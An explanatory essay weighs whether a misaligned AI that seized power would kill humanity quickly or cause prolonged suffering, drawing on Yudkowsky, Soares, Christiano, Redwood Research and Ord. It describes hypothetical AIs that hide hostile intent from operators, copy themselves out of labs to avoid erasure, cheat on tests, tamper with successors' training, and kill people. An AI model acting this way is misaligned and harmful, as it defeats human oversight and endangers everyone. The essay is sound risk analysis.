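# Would a misaligned AI kill people quickly or cause prolonged harm?

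## What the question asks

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict seriously with what its developers intended. Many people who write about AI risk expect that if such a system took power from humanity, it would kill everyone. It would do so because it had other uses for the land, energy and materials that keep people alive, or because they might get in its way, rather than out of cruelty. The best-known statement of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

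The claim has changed little since. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed resentful robots as science fiction and said the danger arises because human survival requires scarce resources. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

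None of these statements gives a timetable or rules out a long and painful end. Not everyone agrees that all humans would die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, says that large fractions of humanity would probably die but that total extinction is unlikely.

Whether a takeover will happen is a separate dispute. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Kraus (2025) judged the book's thesis unproven because nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or how the world will change before superhuman AI arrives. The question of quick death or prolonged harm comes up only if the answers to all three turn out badly. It concerns what would happen to people after a takeover, over what period,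 and how much they would suffer.

### The main terms

Takeover means that misaligned AI gains effectively all power over human affairs. Redwood Research's definition excludes AIs that answer to some group of humans, so a dictator's obedient system would not count. It also excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with people, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals.

Writers in this field often say that an AI "wants" things, meaning only that it acts as if it did. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and lays traps as though it wanted to win. The argument doesn't depend on the program feeling anything.

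Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether people live, die or suffer. This is stricter than caring very little. A builder who cares slightly about frogs may still move them before draining their pond if it takes five minutes. A wholly indifferent AI would not make even that small effort for people unless they were useful to it.

Extinction is the death of every human being, over any length of time. Redwood Research counts only extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, and it treats as dead anyone whose mind an AI has rewritten, without consent, into that of a very different person. On either definition, readers can infer almost nothing about speed from a probability of extinction. An AI that made everyone infertile and let them die of old age would cause extinction, just as one that poisoned everyone would.

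Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future, though they might live comfortably or wretchedly. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both usually counted as existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, so some writers treat the difference between them as secondary. Redwood Research thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% should barely change what anyone does. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the distant universe.

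An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) defines this as suffering that vastly exceeds anything that has occurred on Earth. Much prolonged harm falls short of that. A two-year famine that killed most of humanity would be worse than any famine in history, but it would still be small compared with the outcomes s-risk researchers usually have in mind, which involve far more beings over far longer periods. An s-risk also need not be an existential catastrophe, since most members of a civilisation could flourish while it contained enormous suffering elsewhere.

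### The two ideas behind the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, which he named the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could be very skilled at all three and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom argued that even if objective moral truths exist, a system might plan extremely well but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

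This thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Companies that train systems on human writing to serve human customers are not choosing goals at random.

The second idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to share them. Bostrom listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI whose only aim was to make 32 paperclips could keep consuming resources to recheck that it had made 32. This matters for people because their bodies and surroundings are physical resources and because they might interfere. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) connected these two points in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, arguing that an AI would know people do not want to lose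 the resources they live on and would therefore regard them as a threat to its plans.

Popular versions of Bostrom's argument tend to omit his qualifications. He noted that convergent aims do not reveal which particular actions a superintelligence would take, and that the reasoning is less clear when several AIs of similar power compete. He also noted that in some circumstances an AI might best achieve its goal by promoting human welfare, but warned that it would stop cooperating once killing people served the goal better.

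Sceptics can accept a fair amount of this. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest of the orthogonality step had too much jargon for him to be sure about it. But the two theses do not establish that an AI would be completely indifferent rather than care a little. Soares starts from complete indifference in his essay on why an AI would kill people, and acknowledges that this assumption needs a separate defence.

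### Three lengths of time

"Quickly" can refer to how soon the first deaths follow the takeover, how long passes between the first death and the last, or how long each person takes to die. The same outcome can be quick in one of these senses and slow in another.

Suppose an AI takes over, leaves people alone for ten years while it builds its industry, and then kills all of them within an hour, using a method that works in seconds. Suppose instead that it takes over and immediately diverts the fuel, fertiliser and shipping that farming depends on, so that everyone starves over the following two years.

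| | Delay before the first deaths | Span from first death to last | Time each person takes to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years, then a sudden killing | Ten years | An hour | Seconds |
| Immediate famine | Almost none | Two years | Weeks or months |

Measured from the takeover to the last death, the famine is five times as fast, but it is clearly the worse way to die. Parents watch their children starve, whereas in the other case everyone lives another decade under AI rule and has almost no time to be afraid before dying. A forecast that everyone will be dead within five years of a takeover is consistent with the famine but not with the decade under AI rule, so it does not imply that the deaths would be painless.

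The span can also differ from the time each person takes to die. An epidemic may take years to spread through a population but only days to kill each patient. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, the most prominent advocates of the extinction thesis, illustrate it in their book with a story that includes a long period of human misery. As Kraus summarises it, an AI named Sable starts a horrific plague that lasts for years, and only afterwards improves itself into a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants.

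In that story, people begin dying before the AI has full control, so the delay between takeover and deaths is negative. Redwood Research also considers this possible, because failed takeover attempts could kill many people and mass killing might help a weaker AI win. The speed of the takeover is a separate question, since deaths could continue for decades even if the AI took power in an afternoon.

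All three lengths of time apply only if people die, so none of them covers a person whom an AI keeps alive in misery for forty years.

### Motive and outcome

Even if an AI would not hate anyone, its motive does not settle what would happen to people. The discussion mostly concerns three motives. A cruel AI would act from spite, wanting harm to others as an end in itself. An indifferent AI would give people no weight at all. A slightly caring AI would give people's survival a small weight among much larger aims. Each motive could lead to sudden death, slow death, survival under AI rule or prolonged suffering.

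| Motive | Sudden death | Slow death | Survival under AI rule | Prolonged suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | It wants people dead and sees no reason to wait | It draws the killing out | It keeps people as humiliated subjects | It torments them and prevents their deaths |
| Indifferent | It removes a possible threat in one stroke | Its factories gradually ruin the climate and the harvests | It finds living people useful, or another party pays it to spare them | It experiments on people or uses them as hostages |
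| Slightly caring | It kills early in a war that it might otherwise lose | It shelters a few people and lets the rest starve | It leaves people enough of the Earth to live on | It keeps people alive in conditions that it wrongly takes to be good for them |

Some entries are more likely than others. An AI that cares slightly about people is more likely to let them survive, and an indifferent AI would not torment them as an end in itself. But there are arguments for some of the stranger combinations. Redwood Research describes an AI with a very small wish to keep humans alive that might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, keeping the remaining people in a shelter. They would survive but lose nearly everything else that people value. In the same essay, Redwood considers an AI that harms people as part of a threat, perhaps on behalf of another system that pays it, and expects the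 victims' fate to be worse than death. An AI could carry out such a threat even if it were indifferent to people.

Human history supports this too. Baumann (2017) observes in *S-risks* that new technology combined with insufficient concern for others has sometimes caused vast amounts of suffering. Farmers who keep hens in cages, for example, are rarely trying to hurt them. A typology from the Center for Reducing Suffering separates incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product, from agential ones, in which somebody intends it, and natural ones, which need no agent.

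Even if we were confident that a misaligned AI would not want people to suffer, we would therefore still need to ask whether they would suffer anyway.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different parts of the question. Theoretical arguments such as Bostrom's predict what an agent would do from its assumed goals, so they are only as reliable as that assumption. Physical estimates assume a rate of industrial growth and calculate when waste heat or lost sunlight would make the Earth unlivable. They help estimate how long the deaths would take, but they cannot show that an AI would choose to grow at that rate. Scenarios and feasibility studies examine whether a particular route to mass death could work, but they don't show that an AI would take it.

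Experiments on present-day models come closest to direct evidence about motive, since researchers can watch what an AI system does when its instructions conflict with its apparent aims. But those systems do not hold power over humanity, and one that did might behave differently. Experts combine all of this into numerical forecasts, but they have mostly read the same arguments, so a survey of them adds less independent information than its sample size suggests.

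Past events, the usual starting point for a forecast, help only a little here. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, which are groups of roughly similar cases that give a forecaster a starting probability. He conceded that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly says that conventional evidence-based methods are hard to apply to s-risks because comparable cases and clear feedback are lacking.

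## The argument that an indifferent AI would kill, and kill fast

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who accept that an AI might not care about them but don't see why it would bother to kill them. They reason that the universe is enormous, so an AI with plans for it might leave the Earth alone. Soares didn't claim his answer was new, since it collects points he had been making aloud for some time. Yudkowsky had separately worked out the argument that an AI would kill fast a little earlier.

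### Why it would kill at all

Soares set out the essay as a string of objections and replies. Put in order, the case goes like this:

1. The AI is wholly indifferent to people and to any other creatures that can feel. It can pursue its aims better with more resources.
2. Living things contain usable energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. The AI would harvest that energy whenever it got out more than it spent on the harvest.
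3. The far larger supply of energy in the sun does not protect people, because the AI can take both.
4. Even if the AI never touched a living thing, capturing the sun's output would be fatal. Soares has in mind a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star. Without sunlight the Earth would freeze.
5. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that one might be a serious competitor. Killing everyone looks easier than making every factory and power plant robust against a future rival, and easier than policing humanity indefinitely.
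6. People could not buy their safety by trading. Once the AI can rearrange matter well enough, it can turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner than the person was.
7. The AI therefore kills everyone, and it has more than one sufficient reason to do so.

To the objection that humans are far more powerful than cows and have not wiped them out, Soares answers that nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something people want more than a cow. His other example is horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. Those that remain exist mostly because some people enjoy having them. He says an AI that enjoyed having people around in the same way would not kill them, but nobody knows how to build one.

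The reasons differ a good deal in strength. One is that an AI could burn living things for fuel. Soares estimated that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he warned that he was quoting the figure from memory and hadn't checked it for years. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet gets from the sun in ten days. That might give an AI in a hurry a useful head start, but it would add very little for an AI that was about to capture the sun's entire output.

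Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, pressed this point in the comments under the essay. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He called the fuel a rounding error and said the main benefit would be the freedom to industrialise without keeping the Earth habitable. He thought that keeping it habitable would slow the AI down by something more like a month than a year, or by hours or days on the assumptions common at MIRI.

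Even a trillionth is a gain, so a wholly indifferent AI would kill for it. But almost any reason to keep people alive, even a faint one, would outweigh a gain that small, so the conclusion depends on the AI being completely indifferent. Soares did not dispute this, and he added a note to the top of the essay saying that it dealt only with a truly indifferent AI. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

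The point about rival AIs is stronger, but commenters disputed it too. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that posting several superintelligent guards to every living person would take little energy compared with what people's bodies already use. Soares thought it would be simpler for an AI not to leave clever enemies alive.

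Both sides could be right about different periods. An AI that has covered a continent with factories would need only a small share of its resources to guard people. Killing people would be most useful to an AI in the first weeks after a takeover, when it may have few machines of its own and people still have data centres and engineers who know how to use them.

This is also the only one of Soares's reasons that gives the AI a deadline. If an AI kills people because it wants the sunlight, they die when its collectors are finished, which could take a long time. But if it kills them because they might help to build a competitor, it has to do so before they can. After saying that the AI would take people apart once it could make something better from them, Soares added in a footnote that it would really do so earlier, to stop them from creating other AIs.

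### Why it would strike everyone at once

Yudkowsky set out the argument about timing in September 2021, in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Tallinn had thought a slow catastrophe was a real possibility. He reasoned that an AI would maximise its probability of winning rather than its speed, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He also thought the AI would first send probes towards the most distant galaxies it could still reach, and could deal with the solar system later.

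Yudkowsky replied that leaving people alone would be risky for the AI, since they might build another general AI inside the solar system. He argued that killing them was the obvious way to prevent that and probably the one that used the fewest resources, estimating that it would take a few micrograms of botulinum toxin per person. Tallinn conceded that he had overlooked the threat people would still pose.

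Yudkowsky then accepted Tallinn's premise but drew a different conclusion. He argued that an AI that cared about its chance of success would hide any hostile intentions while it raised that chance from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and would act only when waiting longer was no longer worthwhile. It would then attack everyone at once, because a visible attack would give people time to respond, possibly in a way the AI could not have learned about from the internet or any other source. He imagined microscopic machines, spread around the world beforehand, that killed every person within the same second.

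In Yudkowsky's scenario, people would notice nothing during a delay of unknown length. Then everyone would die within about a second of the first death, each of them almost instantly. Tallinn called the scenario very concrete and saw no obvious fault in it. The two men disagreed less than it first appeared, since both thought the AI might wait before it killed anyone.

Yudkowsky described the period before the attack. A young AI might at first plot openly, because it had not yet worked out that its operators were watching and would react. Once it understood this, it would start to hide, and he expected the operators to misread the change as a sign that their safety training had worked. At some point the AI might copy itself out of the laboratory, though he expected a sensible AI to wait until it was confident of getting away with it. Humanity would then go through a period in which it had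 already lost without knowing it, and finally the AI would attack.

Yudkowsky's first reason that such an AI would stop waiting is that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so every minute of delay slightly reduces what the AI could eventually use.

Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, and *R* the resources still within its reach. An AI that wants the most resources on average will try to maximise *p* × *R*. It should keep waiting as long as *p* is growing faster, in percentage terms, than *R* is shrinking.

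Yudkowsky gave no rate of loss, but suppose one billionth of the reachable universe is lost each year. Improving the odds from 99% to 99.9999% raises *p* by about 1%, which would justify waiting about ten million years. The loss of galaxies alone would therefore give the AI very little reason to hurry.

Yudkowsky said that if people seemed likely to switch on a rival superintelligence soon, an AI would move earlier, because the risk of losing to the rival would matter far more to it than losing a few galaxies. This affects whether death would be quick or prolonged, because an AI that has to move early has worse odds and is less prepared. It may not yet have a machine in reach of every person on Earth.

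Yudkowsky allowed for untidy cases of this kind. An AI might break out while still weak because it expected its developers to erase it and replace it with something it couldn't bargain with. Partly capable AIs might disturb the world for a long time before any of them was strong enough to win. He wrote that if his biases were misleading him anywhere, it was probably here, and that events might start sooner and more chaotically than in his scenarios.

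He also described death in a single second as a lower bound. If a human can think of a strategy that would work for the AI, then the AI should find one at least as good for its own aims. The bound is on how thoroughly humanity should expect to lose. It doesn't limit how long people take to die, because a slower plan could serve the AI better. Yudkowsky said he was much surer of the outcome than of how it would come about.

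Yudkowsky's scenario also explicitly assumes a manufacturing technology that does not exist. Killing everyone looks much harder with more familiar weapons, and a researcher who studied the feasibility wrote in Scientific American that it would be very difficult, though not quite impossible, for an AI to do.

### One AI or several

Christiano offered a different reason for haste in his comments on Soares's essay. If several powerful AIs are fighting one another, industrialising a few days faster may give one of them a much larger share of the resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. He thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He added that a weak AI might kill a great many people during the takeover itself, either by carrying out threats or because it had no other way to make sure people were harmless.

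Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thought the disagreement came from different views on how hard it would be for one AI to gain an advantage decisive enough to keep any conflict short.

Much of the dispute about how people would die depends on whether an AI would have both the means to kill everyone cleanly and a pressing reason to do it soon. A single AI with an overwhelming lead could have the means, but it would have less need to hurry. AIs at war with each other would have strong reasons to hurry, but they would be rushing to build up their industry and weapons. People would die from the war's effects on their food, water and power, over however long that took. Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI with both the urgency and the means to kill perfectly. Such an AI is possible, since it might be far ahead of humanity but only a few months ahead of the next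 laboratory's system. But that is a narrower case than "an indifferent AI takes over", and the argument for speed does not apply to the other cases.

### Would the power come suddenly?

A quick, decisive attack is also more plausible if AI goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in a short time, because there would be little or no period in which an AI could do great damage but not kill everyone.

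Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his pessimism, the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", relies on this idea. It lists 43 reasons to expect that building general AI will kill everyone, and he expected many of these problems to appear after a sharp gain in capability. Christiano replied within about a week, agreeing with roughly half of the list and disputing most of the rest.

In 2026, a reader who is not an alignment researcher and had learned of these arguments from the essay went back through it point by point. The reader still accepted most of the list, including the claim that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill people if its makers failed to align it, but came away with a distinctly worse impression of the essay than expected. The reader found that it relied heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without indicating how powerful that was. Four years of progress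 had also passed without the sharp jump in capabilities, which fit Christiano's view better than the essay's. He had expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks, and had expected those AIs to speed up people's work in fields like software well before any system could design nanotechnology unaided.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the essay concerns systems stronger than any that exist, and that danger need not rise steadily with ability. One commenter imagined a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, whose safety checks look fine until one version cheats on its tests, tampers with the training of its successors and escapes. Another reported that Christiano himself, in a recent conversation, gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

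I think the reassessment bears mainly on how quickly an indifferent AI would kill people, and barely on whether it would. If abilities keep arriving in small steps, the first AI to attack people could easily be one that can't kill everyone quickly. The commenter's imagined release schedule is a good reason not to rely too heavily on this, though, because a small improvement in a model can still make a large difference to whether it would win.

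### Why torture would serve few goals

The reasoning that leads Soares to expect death also counts against cruelty. He and Yudkowsky give most of it on a page titled *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book, where they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Humans would slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI does alone, and doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. Even if a variety of viewpoints were valuable, the AI could get more variety, for less energy, by designing many different artificial minds.

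Yudkowsky and Soares aimed this argument at optimists who hope that AI will want human company. It applies equally to the fear that AI will keep people prisoner. Captives need food, warmth, air and guarding, and torturing them also takes equipment and attention. An AI with no interest in their pain would have no reason to spend resources on any of this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes the book's version of the argument in his *Book Review*. People will not be useful to a superintelligence or make good trading partners. They will not even make the best pets, because the AI could design something that better met whatever need a pet human did. Living people are also a nuisance, because they might set off nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence, and because keeping them alive limits how much heat the AI's power plants can give off.

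The exceptions that worry people are mostly weak. *How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end*, a forum post, lists several: an AI might be malicious, adopt human suffering as its goal, use people as a source of energy, or torture them to blackmail a benevolent AI. Using people for energy would not work, because a human body gives back less energy than its food contained. Malice and a goal of causing suffering are possible, but an AI with either is not indifferent, so they are objections to the assumption of indifference.

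Blackmail is harder to dismiss, because even an indifferent AI could carry out a threat. The efficiency argument therefore shows that an indifferent AI would not seek suffering for its own sake and would rarely find it useful, but not that it never would. The same writer argued that nobody can rule out eternal torture because a superintelligence is unpredictable by definition. That is true, but it is no reason to think eternal torture is likely.

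### What the 2025 book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares write, in the sentence that gives their book its title, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his *Book Review* and agrees with it, except that he would insert "probably". Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think people can sometimes foresee an endpoint, but that the pathway to it is much harder to predict. They call the fate of humanity an "easy call" but decline to say when humanity would die.

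In the supplement, on the page headed *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. They say the title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison that he will die. A brilliant doctor might save him but leave him paralysed from the neck down, and nobody would think that a reason to drink.

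The comparison is aimed at people who take comfort in unlikely escapes. It also shows that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think survival would necessarily be good, though they treat survival scenarios as a distraction from the main point. In *Resources for Chapter 5* they describe two of their replies as central: an AI would nearly always have something better to use than people, and it probably would not care about people at all. Neither reply bears on how much dying would hurt. An AI that consumes the Earth for resources might poison everyone first, or it might start digging while people are still alive.

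### Why "not cruel" does not mean "painless"

An indifferent AI would have no motive either to cause people pain or to prevent it, so its lack of hatred does not imply that it would kill them quickly.

Suppose an AI scores ways of getting rid of people by the materials, time and risk of failure each involves, and prefers the lowest score. One method kills everyone in seconds and scores 1,000. Another starves them over two years and scores 999. A wholly indifferent AI chooses starvation. It doesn't want anyone to starve, but it gives no weight to preventing it, so a one-point difference decides the choice. If the scores were reversed, it would choose the quick method, and people would die painlessly only because that method happened to score lower.

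An AI that cared very slightly about people might use the one extra unit of resources, even if it would never give up the Earth for their sake. Christiano's point about small preferences applies here as well as to survival. When two options require nearly the same resources, even a faint concern for people, or a faint dislike of them, determines which one the AI chooses.

An AI would probably kill quickly if people could fight back, because a slow killing would put it in danger. This is the best argument for expecting a painless end, and it comes from Yudkowsky's account of an AI that stays hidden while it waits to act. An AI trying not to alert people would have a selfish reason to keep their lives normal until the last moment. It would avoid causing famine or years of terror beforehand, since either might provoke people to resist.

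The argument weakens once people are helpless. If the AI began by destroying every advanced chip factory and data centre, people could no longer build a rival, at least for many years, and the AI would lose its most urgent reason to kill them. It could then build over their farmland and let them die as the land and water ran out. Soares would presumably answer that survivors might rebuild, and that killing them to prevent this would take little effort. That may be true of people packed into cities, but hunting down the last scattered groups might not be worth the effort if the AI could wait for them to starve. In that case, most of humanity would die quickly and the rest slowly.

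Each reason for killing carries its own implications for speed:

| Why the AI kills | What sets the pace of the deaths |
|---|---|
| To prevent a rival AI | The AI's ability to reach everyone at once, or the length of the fight if it can't |
| To use living things as fuel | How quickly it can carry out the harvest |
| To capture the sun's energy | How quickly its collectors cut off the light |
| To outpace other AIs in a war | How badly the war and the industry behind it damage food, water and power supplies |

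Only the threat of a rival AI gives an indifferent AI a reason to kill people quickly. In the other cases, how quickly people die depends on how quickly the AI carries out some other project.

A cheap poison may not kill quickly. Yudkowsky mentioned botulinum toxin to show how little it would cost to kill each person. In ordinary botulism, the toxin takes hours or days to act, and it paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, while the patient is usually still conscious. In Yudkowsky's story, death comes within a single second only because of the imaginary machines he added.

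## Whether an AI would care enough to spare people

Soares argued only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano thought the main question was whether a real AI would be like that. If killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, as he guessed, even a tiny preference for or against people would determine whether it spared them.

To show how small these amounts are, Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He said most societies would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

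### What a delay would cost

Christiano's figures were guesses, but they can be checked using astronomy. For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deaths after a takeover, thinks that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. During that time, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of the AI's reach.

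The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated how many. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three of them slip away each year. He put the yearly loss at roughly one part in five billion, the same rate that he gave in *The Precipice* (2020). The rest is simple division:

- A year's delay costs 1/5,000,000,000 of the reachable universe.
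- A month's delay costs a twelfth of that, or 1/60,000,000,000.

An AI that waited a month would therefore lose about a quarter of one galaxy out of 20 billion. A loss of one billionth corresponds to a delay of five years, and a loss of one trillionth to about two days. Christiano's range is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of the delay.

Ord found that the proportion lost is similar for spacecraft travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. His figures assume that the universe will keep expanding faster and faster, which most cosmologists accept but have not proved. Yudkowsky's patient AI, which hides while it improves its odds, would have less reason to hurry than in the earlier illustration, which assumed a loss five times as fast.

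Such an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving people the sun, compared with what it would lose by delaying a month. Ord counted at least 10²¹ stars within reach, so the delay would lose it more than ten billion times as much as giving up one star for good.

### Where a small motive might come from

Training might give an AI some concern for people. Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on giving those creatures what they want. Human preferences are also messy and varied, and he expects an AI's to be messy too. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely at least one favours people. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for seeming kind.

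As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents in our evolution. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what to whom. Other evolved species might have had similar accidents, but AIs would not. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If ten different things each pushed humans towards it, some other set of things would probably push other minds the same way. He was more persuaded by Yudkowsky's point that evolution had little time to reshape humans after they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, the AI might lose it.

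Human kindness to animals is not very reassuring either. People spend some money on protecting animals and vastly more on eating them. Christiano answers that people kill cows because they gain something substantial from it, while an AI that was already secure would gain almost nothing from killing people. That seems right, but it means that the human example supports only a very weak kindness, which gives way when being kind requires giving up something substantial.

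The other possible source is trade. An AI might expect to meet aliens one day who would pay for living humans, or at least for a record of them. Redwood Research also takes seriously trade with beings that the AI will never meet or hear from. It sounds absurd, but the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Somewhere far away, a civilisation has built a powerful AI that does what it wants. The civilisation would like other species to survive their own failed attempts.
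2. It can't send messages to the AI that took over the Earth, but it can work out roughly how such an AI would think. The Earth's AI can likewise work out that civilisations of this kind probably exist.
3. The distant civilisation adopts a policy. If it predicts that AIs like the Earth's would spare their makers, it will use some of its own resources for things that those AIs value, such as paperclips.
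4. The Earth's AI wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. It concludes that sparing people is how it gets the extra ones.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade, because neither side can causally affect the other. Christiano mentions a variant in which the distant civilisation simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and rewards the ones that treat their captives well. An AI that had really won would have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

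In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares called it a common confusion to think that agents which reason in this way are friendly to each other. His example was the suggestion that a paperclip-making AI might leave humanity a few stars. He has also argued that someone would still have to offer the AI something in return for sparing people, and that a distant benefactor with paperclips to offer might prefer to trade them for something else, such as giant gold obelisks. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that even if this style of reasoning is correct by its own standard, agents that use it won't necessarily gather more resources than others, so competition may not produce them.

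Greenblatt accepts that the AI would have to care about at least some of these possibilities, which isn't obvious. But he thinks a tiny fraction of powerful beings could offer it enough in return, because sparing people would require so little of it. He concludes that a small motive to spare people is more likely than not, and he bases this somewhat more on trade than on kindness.

The trade argument is hard to test, and it depends on beings for whom there is no evidence. Researchers can at least look in existing systems for kindness learned from training.

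### A billionaire and $77

Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay against a simpler reason for hope, the claim by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replied that the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it in a shell of solar collectors would lose that share of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it just because he can easily spare it.

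People couldn't buy the Earth's sunlight with their work, either. Economists teach that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that this rule assumes both countries will go on existing. It doesn't imply that the weaker country's work is worth more than its land, or that people could make better use of that sunlight than a superintelligence could.

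He also considered the hope that an AI might be satisfied with a few gigawatts. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would treat it as a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build an energetic one to do its work. Greenblatt made a similar point that if several AIs hold power and only some of them want rapid growth, it will happen unless the others reach a deal with them or fight them.

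Commenters complained that the essay ignored Christiano. One noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that Arnault chooses his own causes and that nothing makes humanity special. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that, at $77 each, Arnault would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and that there are far more things than that he could pay for. But a third commenter pointed out that people have an advantage over most of those things because they already exist, so an AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them.

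The essay refutes the argument it was aimed at. Yudkowsky explained at the end that Arnault could easily spend $77 if he wanted to, and that whether he wants to matters far more than the size of his fortune. Christiano would agree with that, but he and Yudkowsky differ about whether an AI would want to spare people.

### A small preference or a small share

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay raised a more serious problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. In the same way, an AI could prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical universe without them, and still kill everyone because it valued what it could do with the extra resources more. Even a billionth of the reachable universe contains whole galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars.

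A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 unit, each star it uses for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, and each star in human hands as a gain of 10. The reader expected such an AI to slow down enough to keep people alive but to give them nothing beyond what they needed.

On Ord's figures, this AI would wait only about 14 minutes to save humanity. It would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people. Waiting a month would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars, which it values at 25 trillion units. That loss is about 3,000 times larger.

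Greenblatt answered that he had a different kind of caring in mind. By slight caring, he means being willing to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of whatever one has. An AI like that could decide to spare people without knowing how many galaxies there are. If it were willing to give up more than one part in 60 billion, it would accept a month's delay. He would say the peach-buyer has a slight preference for apples, which he agrees would not be enough.

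He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, because people have it. Even someone who tries hard to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to treat people's atoms differently from any others.

Greenblatt's critics doubted that AIs would resemble people here. One said that caring by shares describes humans well but is a poor description of systems that developers train by reward. Another attributed it to scope insensitivity, the human habit of ignoring how large a quantity is, and thought it would handicap a superintelligence. Greenblatt replied only that an advanced AI's preferences might not be so simple, and that he didn't think the matter was obvious.

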